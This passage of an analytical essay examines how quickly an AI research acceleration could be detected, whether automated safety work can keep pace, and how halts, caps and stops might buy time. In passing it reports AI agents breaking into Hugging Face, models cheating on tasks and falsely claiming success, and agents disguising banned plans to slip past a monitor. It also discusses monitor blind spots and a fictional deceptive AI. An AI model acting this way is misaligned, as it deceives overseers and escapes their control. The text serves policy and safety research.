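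The July incident might only slightly change someone's estimate of the chance of scheming. Suppose they start from Greenblatt's 25% and think crude cheating of this kind would appear first in 90% of cases in which scheming follows and in 70% of cases in which it never does. (The 90% and 70% are invented.) Seeing the cheating raises their estimate only to 30%, because they expected to see it either way. Suppose they also think that present models would show no sign of scheming in 60% of the cases in which it follows later and in 90% of the others. Seeing no sign of it then lowers the estimate to 22%. To move it much further, they would need evidence that is common in one case and rare in the other, such as a model that behaves well only when it believes people are watching.

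Such evidence might come late. Developers correct the crude misbehaviour they find, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed. These corrections reduce the danger if they teach models to stop cheating, but if they only teach models to avoid being caught, they remove the early signs and leave the danger in place.

Suppose the acceleration starts two doublings after the July break-in, and AI becomes uncontainable six doublings into the acceleration. With the same doubling times as before, people who accept the break-in as the first clear sign have 24 months to respond. Anyone who waits for proof of strategic deception has less than three months if that proof appears four doublings into the acceleration.

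## How soon an acceleration could be noticed

People can use a warning window only once they recognise that it has opened. OpenAI, for example, did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. People also need to know how fast AI is progressing, or they will misjudge how long they have. Under Chan and colleagues' calibration, people have 12.5 months if the first clear sign of danger comes just as research becomes fully automated, four doublings before AI becomes uncontainable. Anyone who hasn't noticed the acceleration will expect 18 months.

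An acceleration is hardest to notice at the start, when noticing it would help most. Suppose improvements in AI software arrive at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, and the average wait falls by 3.6% after each one. The second ten improvements should then take about 31% less time than the first ten. But even if the pace were steady, chance would produce a drop that large about one time in five.

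### An ideal observer

Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to tell an acceleration from a steady pace under nearly ideal conditions. In their model, each improvement multiplies software quality, A, by 1 + h, so h is 0.1 for an improvement of 10%. Improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. The growth exponent ε is the same as λ − β in the growth equation for automated research. Each improvement therefore raises the natural logarithm of the rate by

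ℓ = ε ln(1 + h).

The observer sees every improvement as it arrives. The observer also knows the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be if there were one. After a set number of improvements, the observer decides once whether the rate has been constant or rising from the start. To keep the chance of a wrong answer at or below α in either case, the observer needs about

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

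improvements, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For an error of 5%, z is 1.645.

The cube root appears because evidence builds up slowly at first. After k improvements, the log rates of a steady and an accelerating process differ by kℓ, and the next wait provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that difference. The squares of the numbers from 1 to n add up to about n³/3, so twice as many improvements provide eight times as much evidence.

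With improvements of 10% and Chan and colleagues' exponent of 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, and the formula gives about 29 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30. If software quality starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average and the model reaches infinity after 17.0, so the observer decides with an average of 5.6 months left. By then progress is three times as fast as at the start, and software quality has risen 17-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. With a window of four doublings, as in the example above, even this observer would confirm the acceleration only as the window closed.

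The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements, as Li and colleagues' figures for a 5% error show.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left (5% to 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) |
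| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) |

When progress comes in many small improvements, the observer has more data for the same amount of progress. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because researchers have no agreed way to count improvements. If most progress comes from a few large advances, the observer can decide only very late whether progress has accelerated.

An observer who accepted more mistakes could decide sooner. With an error of 20% instead of 5%, the formula gives about 18 improvements of 10% each, which leaves about eight and a half months. Whether the three extra months justify a one-in-five chance of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm does far less harm if it leads a regulator to ask for more data than if it halts a company's research.

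Real observers know less than this one. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, that means about 48 improvements, with roughly three months left. If the observer also doesn't know the acceleration's strength, no fixed number of improvements is guaranteed to reveal it, because it could be arbitrarily weak. Real observers also don't know when an acceleration began, and they check the data repeatedly, which makes false alarms more likely.

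However, these limits apply only to someone who relies on the timing of improvements. Someone inside a company who sees that AI has just taken over most of the experiments might expect an acceleration before it is noticeable in the pace of improvements.

### Forecasting the time left

Forecasts in this model never become more precise relative to the time left. Each improvement speeds up everything after it by the same factor, so what remains is always a faster copy of the whole process. At the start of the 10% case, the 5% to 95% range for the time left to reach infinity is 13.4 to 21.0 months, or from 21% below the average to 24% above it. After 30 improvements, the range is 4.4 to 6.9 months, which is still from 21% below the average to 24% above it.

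Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying any plan based on the model to the current doubling time rather than a date. Suppose a response takes 12 months to put in place and needs a 95% chance of being ready in time. If each improvement doubles software quality, people have to start while the next doubling is expected to take at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calibration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the response would have to begin before full automation. If each improvement raises quality by 10%, people could start up to about two months after full automation, but by then the ideal observer would have seen only about three of the 30 improvements needed to confirm the acceleration.

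Uncertainty about r, the returns to research effort, widens the forecast much further. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision. That range implies a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of it taking more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

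Li and colleagues say that these illustrations of a stylised model are not forecasts. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, treats every improvement as permanent and independent of the others, and keeps the growth exponent constant. But it shows that an acceleration can be well under way before it can be detected in the record of past progress.

### What real observers can see

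Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to show that its capabilities index had risen faster since April 2024, so the finding came about 20 months or more after the change. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year instead of 8. After six months, the best models were only 3.5 points above the old trend, a gap that a single unusually strong model could explain. After 20 months they were about 12 points above it. Somebody might have done the analysis sooner, and Epoch was looking for a single change of pace rather than a continuing acceleration, but 20 months is longer than the whole acceleration in the 10% case. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 about a year after that date, even though it had access to the company's unreleased models.

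Most observers don't have such access. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside knows. Even when a company shares data, outsiders may learn little. A chart that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that the rise began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The public learned of the jump about six weeks after it began and could only guess at the cause.

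Public benchmarks can also miss an acceleration. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that benchmarks of research ability mostly cover software engineering rather than other skills, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Models also quickly reach the top scores, after which a benchmark can't show further progress, however fast it is. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has already reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

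Companies' own figures fill some of these gaps, but outsiders can't check them. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term and measured the result itself. Figures can also measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Anyone can count manuscripts immediately, but it takes longer to find out which results are correct and useful.

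People who accept the same figures may still disagree about what they mean. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers took AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation was on the way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Indicators that could shorten the lag

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The most direct measure of pace is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a given test result. A large and sustained improvement would be good evidence of acceleration. But an annual figure would appear only once or twice in 17 months, so companies would have to calculate it more often for it to provide early warning.

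Other metrics could change before the pace of progress does, including the share of a company's computing power used to run AI systems internally, computing's share of research spending, the number of human researchers and how those researchers spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. If a company were handing research over to AI, several of these things would probably change before anyone could measure the effect on progress. But each change could have other causes, and AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. The earliest indicators are therefore the least conclusive, so it helps to combine them. For example, AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if people were also finding more defects in its work.

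Some of the metrics would help people recognise danger rather than acceleration. A company could count attempts by AI systems to subvert its research. It could also instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and measure how often its safeguards detect the sabotage. This test shows whether people would catch sabotage, but not whether an AI would attempt it without being told to.

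*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that defect counts are lagging indicators, as their proponents acknowledge, and that there is no definite level at which they show automation has become excessive. Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its research and on its ability to oversee its agents, but it has not proposed values that would trigger limits. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" concerns the overall pace of progress, which is harder to measure.

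Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, the time each round of improvement takes. He considers the times for initial training and subsequent reinforcement learning especially important. Companies know these times directly, so nobody has to infer them from noisy test scores. The reports would show whether rounds were getting shorter and how close they were to a practical minimum.

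Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out growth towards infinity, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached yet. This limitation matters less for the warning window, which depends only on the next few doublings. Better estimates of r would help to predict those doublings, but Chan and colleagues explain that such estimates would require data on how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.

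### What companies have to report

Existing laws require some reporting on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers of frontier models to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

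The summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent checks. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January and then modifies it every day in February. If the company judges each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose any of them, even if together they alter the system substantially.

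Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in both if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't recognised, and these reports don't cover the pace of research when nothing has gone wrong. California also protects employees who raise concerns about critical safety risks. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies them to regulators but doesn't disclose which systems they run internally.

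Europe's rules are less explicit. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the European Union's AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers models a company uses only internally. The paper argues that the Act can cover them, unless the company builds and uses them solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exception should not include AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Even if the Act applies to internal systems, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. A company must give them detailed reports on a model only when it puts the model on the market.

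A quarterly report may also be too slow. In the 10% case, software quality rises about 1.6-fold in the first three months after full automation. Suppose a company files a report just before the thirtieth improvement, when the ideal observer would first be confident that progress was accelerating. By the time the next report is due, software quality will have risen another sevenfold, or almost three doublings.

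## Whether faster safety work makes up for the lost months

A shorter warning window might do no harm if people can get more done in it. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast, so that a three-year window shrinks to 3.6 months. If AI also makes safety research ten times as fast, people can do three years' worth of safety work in those 3.6 months and are as well protected as before. On this view, people should measure the window by how much protective work they can finish in it rather than by calendar time.

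In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI speeds up AI research. In the second, people safely use AI to speed up protective work, which lets them safely use more capable AI for still more of that work. People stay safe as long as the second loop outpaces the first or helps them restrain it. Protective work here means learning to build capable systems safely, estimating how dangerous they are, and restraining their development where necessary. AI could help with all of this, for example by finding better training methods, watching for rogue AI, forecasting risks or designing ways to verify a treaty.

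Carlsmith doesn't claim that this will work. It requires what he calls a sweet spot, a range of capability in which AI can greatly improve people's protection but can't yet overpower them. There may be no such range, or AI may pass through it too quickly. In Chan and colleagues' calibration, a sweet spot two doublings wide lasts about eight months if it begins at full automation, but less than a month if it begins eight doublings later. Even the shorter period might be enough if what matters is the amount of work done rather than the time available, provided somebody assigns the AI to safety work as soon as the sweet spot begins.

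### What automated safety researchers have achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

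According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days on the problem. Agents running Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which would take one person 20 working weeks. The methods worked less well elsewhere. Claw Times, relying partly on another outlet's analysis, reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. It also reports no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried the best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

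Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role people had played in this study. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents needed people to propose directions. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

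For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. A method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. The program also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Agents could read one another's results before trying again.

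For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a further test.

They also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, and gave each up to eight hours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a fairer test of Clark's point, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had chosen the failures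 and the benchmarks.

In the part of the study most relevant to an accelerating loop, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the weaker and stronger models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. The result doesn't show what would happen across a larger gap.

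These experiments support the reply for failures that people already know how to measure. New or very rare failures have no benchmark for agents to improve on. Others may appear only when a system works alone for days. An agent with 48 hours can run dozens of half-hour trials but can't finish a three-day one. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

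### Work that stays slow

Some protective work, such as passing a law or building a factory, takes just as long however fast AI becomes. In the hypothetical example below, protection requires 18 months of research followed by six months of this slower work. AI speeds up the research exactly as much as it speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

| Speed of AI research | Warning window | Safety research | Slow steps | Total time needed |
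|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 18 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 6 months | 7.8 months |
| 30 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 6 months | 6.6 months |

At the original pace of AI progress, people finish the safety work a year early. At three times that pace they finish just in time, and at ten times they are more than four months late. Faster safety research can't solve this, because even if AI did all the research instantly, there would be too little time for the six months of slow work once progress was more than six times as fast.

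Vaccine production and distribution have this problem. Chan and colleagues add that the order of advances could make it worse, for example if AI that can help design a pathogen arrives before adequate safeguards against misuse. Carlsmith hopes AI could also help develop rapid diagnostic tests and better protective equipment, but people would have to manufacture and distribute those too.

Cybersecurity is more favourable, because both attack and defence consist mostly of software. Carlsmith argues that AI could greatly improve overall security if it could prove mathematically that enough of the world's code is secure. However, a repaired program protects only the organisations that have installed it, and hospitals and small companies may take much longer to do so than an AI takes to find the next flaw.

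AI could also draft laws, find compromises between negotiators and explain technical evidence to them. This would speed up preparation, but legislators and governments would still have to understand a proposal well enough to agree to it. They could delegate more of these decisions to AI, but the hard part would then be deciding whether the AI deserves their trust.

### Work that is hard to check

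A company can test directly whether a new model is more capable, but it can't safely find out whether the model would seize power by giving it the chance. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what that evidence implies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating this work could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

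If people train an AI by rewarding research they approve of, it learns to produce research that looks right to them, so the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in research on a new system, nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

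A large amount of evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all fail, perhaps because copies of the same model designed them, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. A thousand more tests with the same flaw would not bring it below 5%. Three years' worth of automated research may therefore provide much less protection than three years of work by people with different methods and assumptions.

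In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, the mistake might become apparent only after developers have deployed a misaligned system.

The AIs that help with safety research may be misaligned. Carlsmith warns that an AI seeking power would have a reason to sabotage safety research while doing capability research well. Capability research would then speed up more than safety research, even if both got the same amount of labour. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, though a few disguised a banned plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor ran on the same model as most of the agents,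 so it might miss the same problems they do.

Some people conclude that humans must make radical progress on alignment themselves before AI can safely help with it. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in 2024 that this progress would first require enhancing human intelligence. Carlsmith takes the objections seriously but thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help before trying hard to use it.

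### A race between capability and oversight

Companies may also put their automated researchers to work on capabilities first. Better capabilities bring in revenue, and because they are easier to measure, AI may learn to improve them before it can do much for safety. Li and colleagues modelled a company that gives a fixed share θ (theta) of its automated researchers to oversight, which here includes alignment research, control and monitoring. Capability A and oversight S grow according to

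dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ,

dS/dt = cₛ × S^(1−βₛ) × (θkA)^λₛ.

The first line is the growth equation for fully automated research, with only part of the workforce assigned to it. In the second line, λₛ measures how much extra labour helps oversight research, βₛ measures how quickly oversight becomes harder to improve, and c, cₛ and k are constants.

Suppose oversight has kept pace so far, so that S is proportional to A. Capability's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), as it is without oversight, and oversight's is then proportional to A^(λₛ−βₛ). As A rises, whichever has the larger exponent eventually grows faster. The share θ only multiplies these rates by constants, which a large enough A outweighs. A fixed share therefore doesn't change which grows faster in the long run unless the two exponents are equal, in which case the ratio of oversight to capability settles at a level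 that depends on θ.

This long-run result may arrive too late to matter, though. Chan and colleagues' values give capability an exponent of 0.39. If λₛ and βₛ are both 1, oversight's exponent is zero, so oversight eventually falls behind whatever its share. But raising that share from 10% to 50% makes oversight grow about 11 times as fast relative to capability, and capability has to double nine times before its larger exponent cancels this gain. If the warning window lasts only three or four doublings, the share could determine whether oversight is good enough until the window closes. Li and colleagues warn that the model does not show fixed safety spending to be useless.

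The result depends on the strong assumptions that AI does all the research, capability growth keeps accelerating without reaching any limit, and the company never changes the share. The model also treats the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of safety, although oversight might only need to reach a certain level.

A company could instead raise the share of automated researchers it moves to other work as capability grows. With Chan and colleagues' values, capability growth would stop accelerating and become exponential if that share reached 47% by the time capability had risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it had risen a thousandfold. Even this may not be enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, the share approaches 100% and oversight still falls behind, because extra labour helps oversight less than it helps capability research, and oversight improvements get harder to find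 more quickly. They suggest measuring these two effects, λₛ and βₛ, as well as safety budgets. βₛ may be high because, according to Bowkis and colleagues, more capable systems can misbehave in more ways, so researchers have more to test for and prevent.

### Which tasks can catch up

The reply works best for tasks that AI can do on a computer, that have a reliable test and that need few human decisions. Correcting known failures and repairing software meet these conditions fairly well. For such tasks, a late month could be worth ten early ones, and Carlsmith notes that people may waste precious time by attempting safety work before slightly better AI makes it far more efficient. The reply applies better to designing vaccines and other physical defences than to producing and distributing them.

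The speedup in safety work doesn't extend to passing laws, reaching agreements between countries or building public understanding, so people who expect an acceleration have reason to do these first. If they finished the six months of slow steps in the example before the first warning sign, the remaining 18 months of research would fit into the window at any speed.

People can't finish judging the safety of a much more capable system until it exists. AI can supply more evidence for this judgement, but people still need time to check that evidence unless they already have good reason to trust the AI that produced it.

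## When a slowdown would buy the most time

People could also gain time by slowing AI progress, and how much they gain depends on how and when they do it. A halt suspends progress for a fixed period, such as six months. A cap limits the pace of progress. A stop at a chosen capability level lets developers go as fast as they like until they reach it, then holds them there until they meet some condition.

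### The arithmetic of halts, caps and stops

The table shows how long four doublings of software quality take at different stages, with and without a slowdown that applies only to those four. It uses Chan and colleagues' calibration for fully automated research, in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The slowdown is one of two caps on the pace of progress. The first holds every doubling at 4.5 months, the calibration's starting pace. The second keeps the pace from rising further once the cap takes effect.

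| | Doublings 1 to 4 | Doublings 5 to 8 | Doublings 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12.5 months | 4.2 months | 1.4 months |
| Six-month halt | 18.5 months | 10.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Cap at 4.5 months per doubling | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Cap at the pace when it takes effect | 18 months | 6 months | 2 months |

Capping progress at one doubling every 4.5 months adds 36 months over all twelve doublings, including 5.5 months over the first four and 16.6 over the last four. A government that acted only after the fourth doubling could still gain about 30 months, but it would have to cut the pace of progress to a third. After the eighth doubling, it would have to cut the pace to a ninth. Keeping the pace from rising further would require less of developers, but doing so after the eighth doubling adds less than three weeks.

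A six-month halt delays everyone who obeys it by six months whenever it happens, but a late halt postpones far more progress. A halt at the start would postpone 1.4 doublings, while one after the fourth doubling would postpone more than eleven. After the eighth, the equation reaches infinity in about two months, so it can't describe the effect of a six-month halt, but even a one-month halt would postpone 2.4 doublings. The timing matters if a rival keeps going, because the rival can make much more progress during a late halt.

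A halt also adds its full length only if progress resumes at its earlier pace. Suppose companies halt for six months at the start but keep buying chips and collecting ideas, and progress then runs twice as fast as it would have. The first four doublings take 6.25 months instead of 12.5, so even with the halt they finish slightly sooner than they would have without one. People would still have had six months to study a system that wasn't changing, but capabilities would rise faster afterwards.

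A stop at a chosen level has no fixed length, but developers have to stop in time. Suppose they need a month to notice that they have reached the level and shut down the research. Software quality rises by about 15% in that month at the start of the process, and fivefold after eight doublings. If the chosen level is two doublings (a factor of four) below the point at which people can no longer contain AI, developers stop in time at the start of the process but pass that point after eight doublings.

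### Acting at the onset of automated research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or engage in significant deception. Current models can do both, so developers can learn from them how training goes wrong.

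*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises rough notes on how a responsible AI company should act, gives two reasons for slowing down late rather than early: more capable AI speeds up safety work more, and researchers can study more powerful systems.

Taken alone, these reasons would justify delaying a slowdown indefinitely. The arithmetic gives a reason to start one when automated research begins, because the systems are already informative and useful by then but the period of rapid progress is still ahead. This is also the last point at which developers could gain as much time by holding their current pace, without slowing down, as they would under the stricter cap.

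This advantage could disappear very quickly. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times as fast. If so, freezing the pace just after that jump would keep it at the higher level, and four doublings would take little more than two months. To preserve the advantage, the cap would have to be based on the pace before the jump.

### The case for acting earlier

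Waiting for an acceleration to start before slowing down is risky if nobody can tell when it starts. In Li and colleagues' model, with improvements of 10%, even an ideal observer could confirm an acceleration only after about four doublings.

Dangerous systems may also exist already. Amodei worries that 6 to 12 months after his September essay, agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

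A cap set in advance would deal with part of the first problem. If a government capped AI progress today at its recent pace, the cap would constrain nobody until progress sped up, so the government would not need to predict when the speedup would begin. It would still need to measure the pace, which is difficult even with access to a company's own data. A limit on the computing power a company may give its automated researchers would probably be easier to check, although more efficient software would gradually weaken it.

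Developers can address dangers that are already present by restricting what their systems can access, without holding back all progress. A short halt now would also use up time that might be more useful later, when better AI can speed up safety research.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years. He doesn't believe that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field), even with AI doing some of the safety research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for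 decades, until people have developed and implemented proper safeguards.

The main objection to such a long stop is that it might collapse before people have solved the problem. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes Lifland's colleagues, who think that even a well-run complete stop would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. They would prefer a complete stop to their own plan if they expected the agreement to last and thought that somewhat more capable AI would add little to safety work. Some versions of the stop are close to their plan anyway, because they let development resume after several years of study.

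Slowing down early has almost no downside if a rival makes most of its progress by stealing the leader's models and methods, because the rival then slows down when the leader does. The leader can match the pace the rival could manage alone, and both take longer to reach dangerous capabilities.

### The case for acting later

The roadmap's default is to pause much later, but it assumes a company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months and can slow down only until they catch up. The notes recommend spending most of this lead once AI is capable enough that it could take over both AI research and safety research if it were aligned. Researchers would use the pause to try to align it well enough to be trusted with that work.

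Governments that act later could also have better evidence. A government that has seen proof of strategic deception would more easily justify a costly slowdown than one that has only seen agents cheat on a test.

But if someone waits until the ninth doubling for this evidence, the next four doublings take 1.4 months. In that time, people have to agree on what the evidence means and stop the research. Methods of controlling AI might also fail before the pause begins. The roadmap accepts some of this risk to get more time with the most useful systems, and says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of a plan with so few resources.

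More capable AI help also does not always mean more safety work. According to the same notes, human understanding would probably limit the research beyond a certain point. People would have to hold smarter AI back until they had checked its results, so they would gain little from making it smarter still. A late pause is therefore a reasonable use of a few months' lead, but the prospect of more capable help is a weak reason to delay a cap that a government could keep in place for years.

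### What the main proposals would do

The proposals combine halts, caps and stops in different ways. The AI Futures Project has published two detailed scenarios: the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and *AI 2040*, which recommends a course called Plan A. Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it, while Chan et al. and Ord list limits that policymakers could consider.

| Proposal | Trigger | Lever | Length | Condition for resuming or continuing |
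|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Evidence that the leading company's AI is misaligned | The company isolates the system, then shuts it down | Months | A successor whose reasoning people can read |
| Plan A | A series of alarming advances in the late 2020s | Joint US-Chinese control of chips and a shared capability ceiling | About ten years | Confidence that AI is aligned |
| Amodei | Faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in | Evaluators inside companies and agreed limits on pace | An extra year or two | Outside confirmation that companies have taken enough time over safety |
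| Chan and colleagues | Emerging evidence about risks and benefits | Requirements on companies, including limits on capability gains per period | Not specified | Adequate safety measures or broader consent |
| Ord | Reaching certain capability levels, for pauses | Monthly speed limits, enforced pauses or bans on some methods | Not specified | Not specified |

The slowdown in the AI 2027 scenario comes very late. By then, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that makes about a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. After a leaked memo reveals evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, a committee of company leaders and officials votes to restrict it. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, which makes it harder for them to coordinate, and catches the system deceiving its developers. The company then goes back to an older model and builds new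 ones that reason in plain English.

At that pace, a one-week pause delays as much progress as people once made in a year, and OpenBrain has a Chinese competitor only months behind. To preserve OpenBrain's lead, the government gives it computing power from other American companies. By spring 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligent successor. People survive because they catch the deception in time and the new training method works. AI 2027 calls this scenario's technical assumptions optimistic and does not endorse many of the actions in it.

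The second scenario, **Plan A**, starts earlier and lasts much longer. It delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 with a halt, then a cap on capability, then a stop. The United States and China first halt all new training runs while they declare their chips and negotiate. Training then resumes in data centres that both countries can inspect, and companies must publish their research methods. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries.

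In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Companies run these systems in data centres secure enough to contain them even if they are misaligned, and use them for alignment research. Around 2040, if people are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over the most dangerous powers of government, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after in the scenario, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the aligned systems said they needed that long.

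Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two because the agreement becomes harder to maintain over time. The scenario's creators expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Better chips and methods would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI without large data centres. Treaties also tend to break down. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Even if governments followed Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

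In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building chips. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without Plan A. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. A warning window of 12.5 months would shrink to about two weeks in 2033 and to less than a day in 2040. Companies could also immediately adopt all the methods the agreement had prohibited.

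How much harm Plan A's chips could do depends on what would have happened without them. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, making it faster does little additional harm. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented one, the chips could make it possible. Plan A relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres if the agreement fails, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat.

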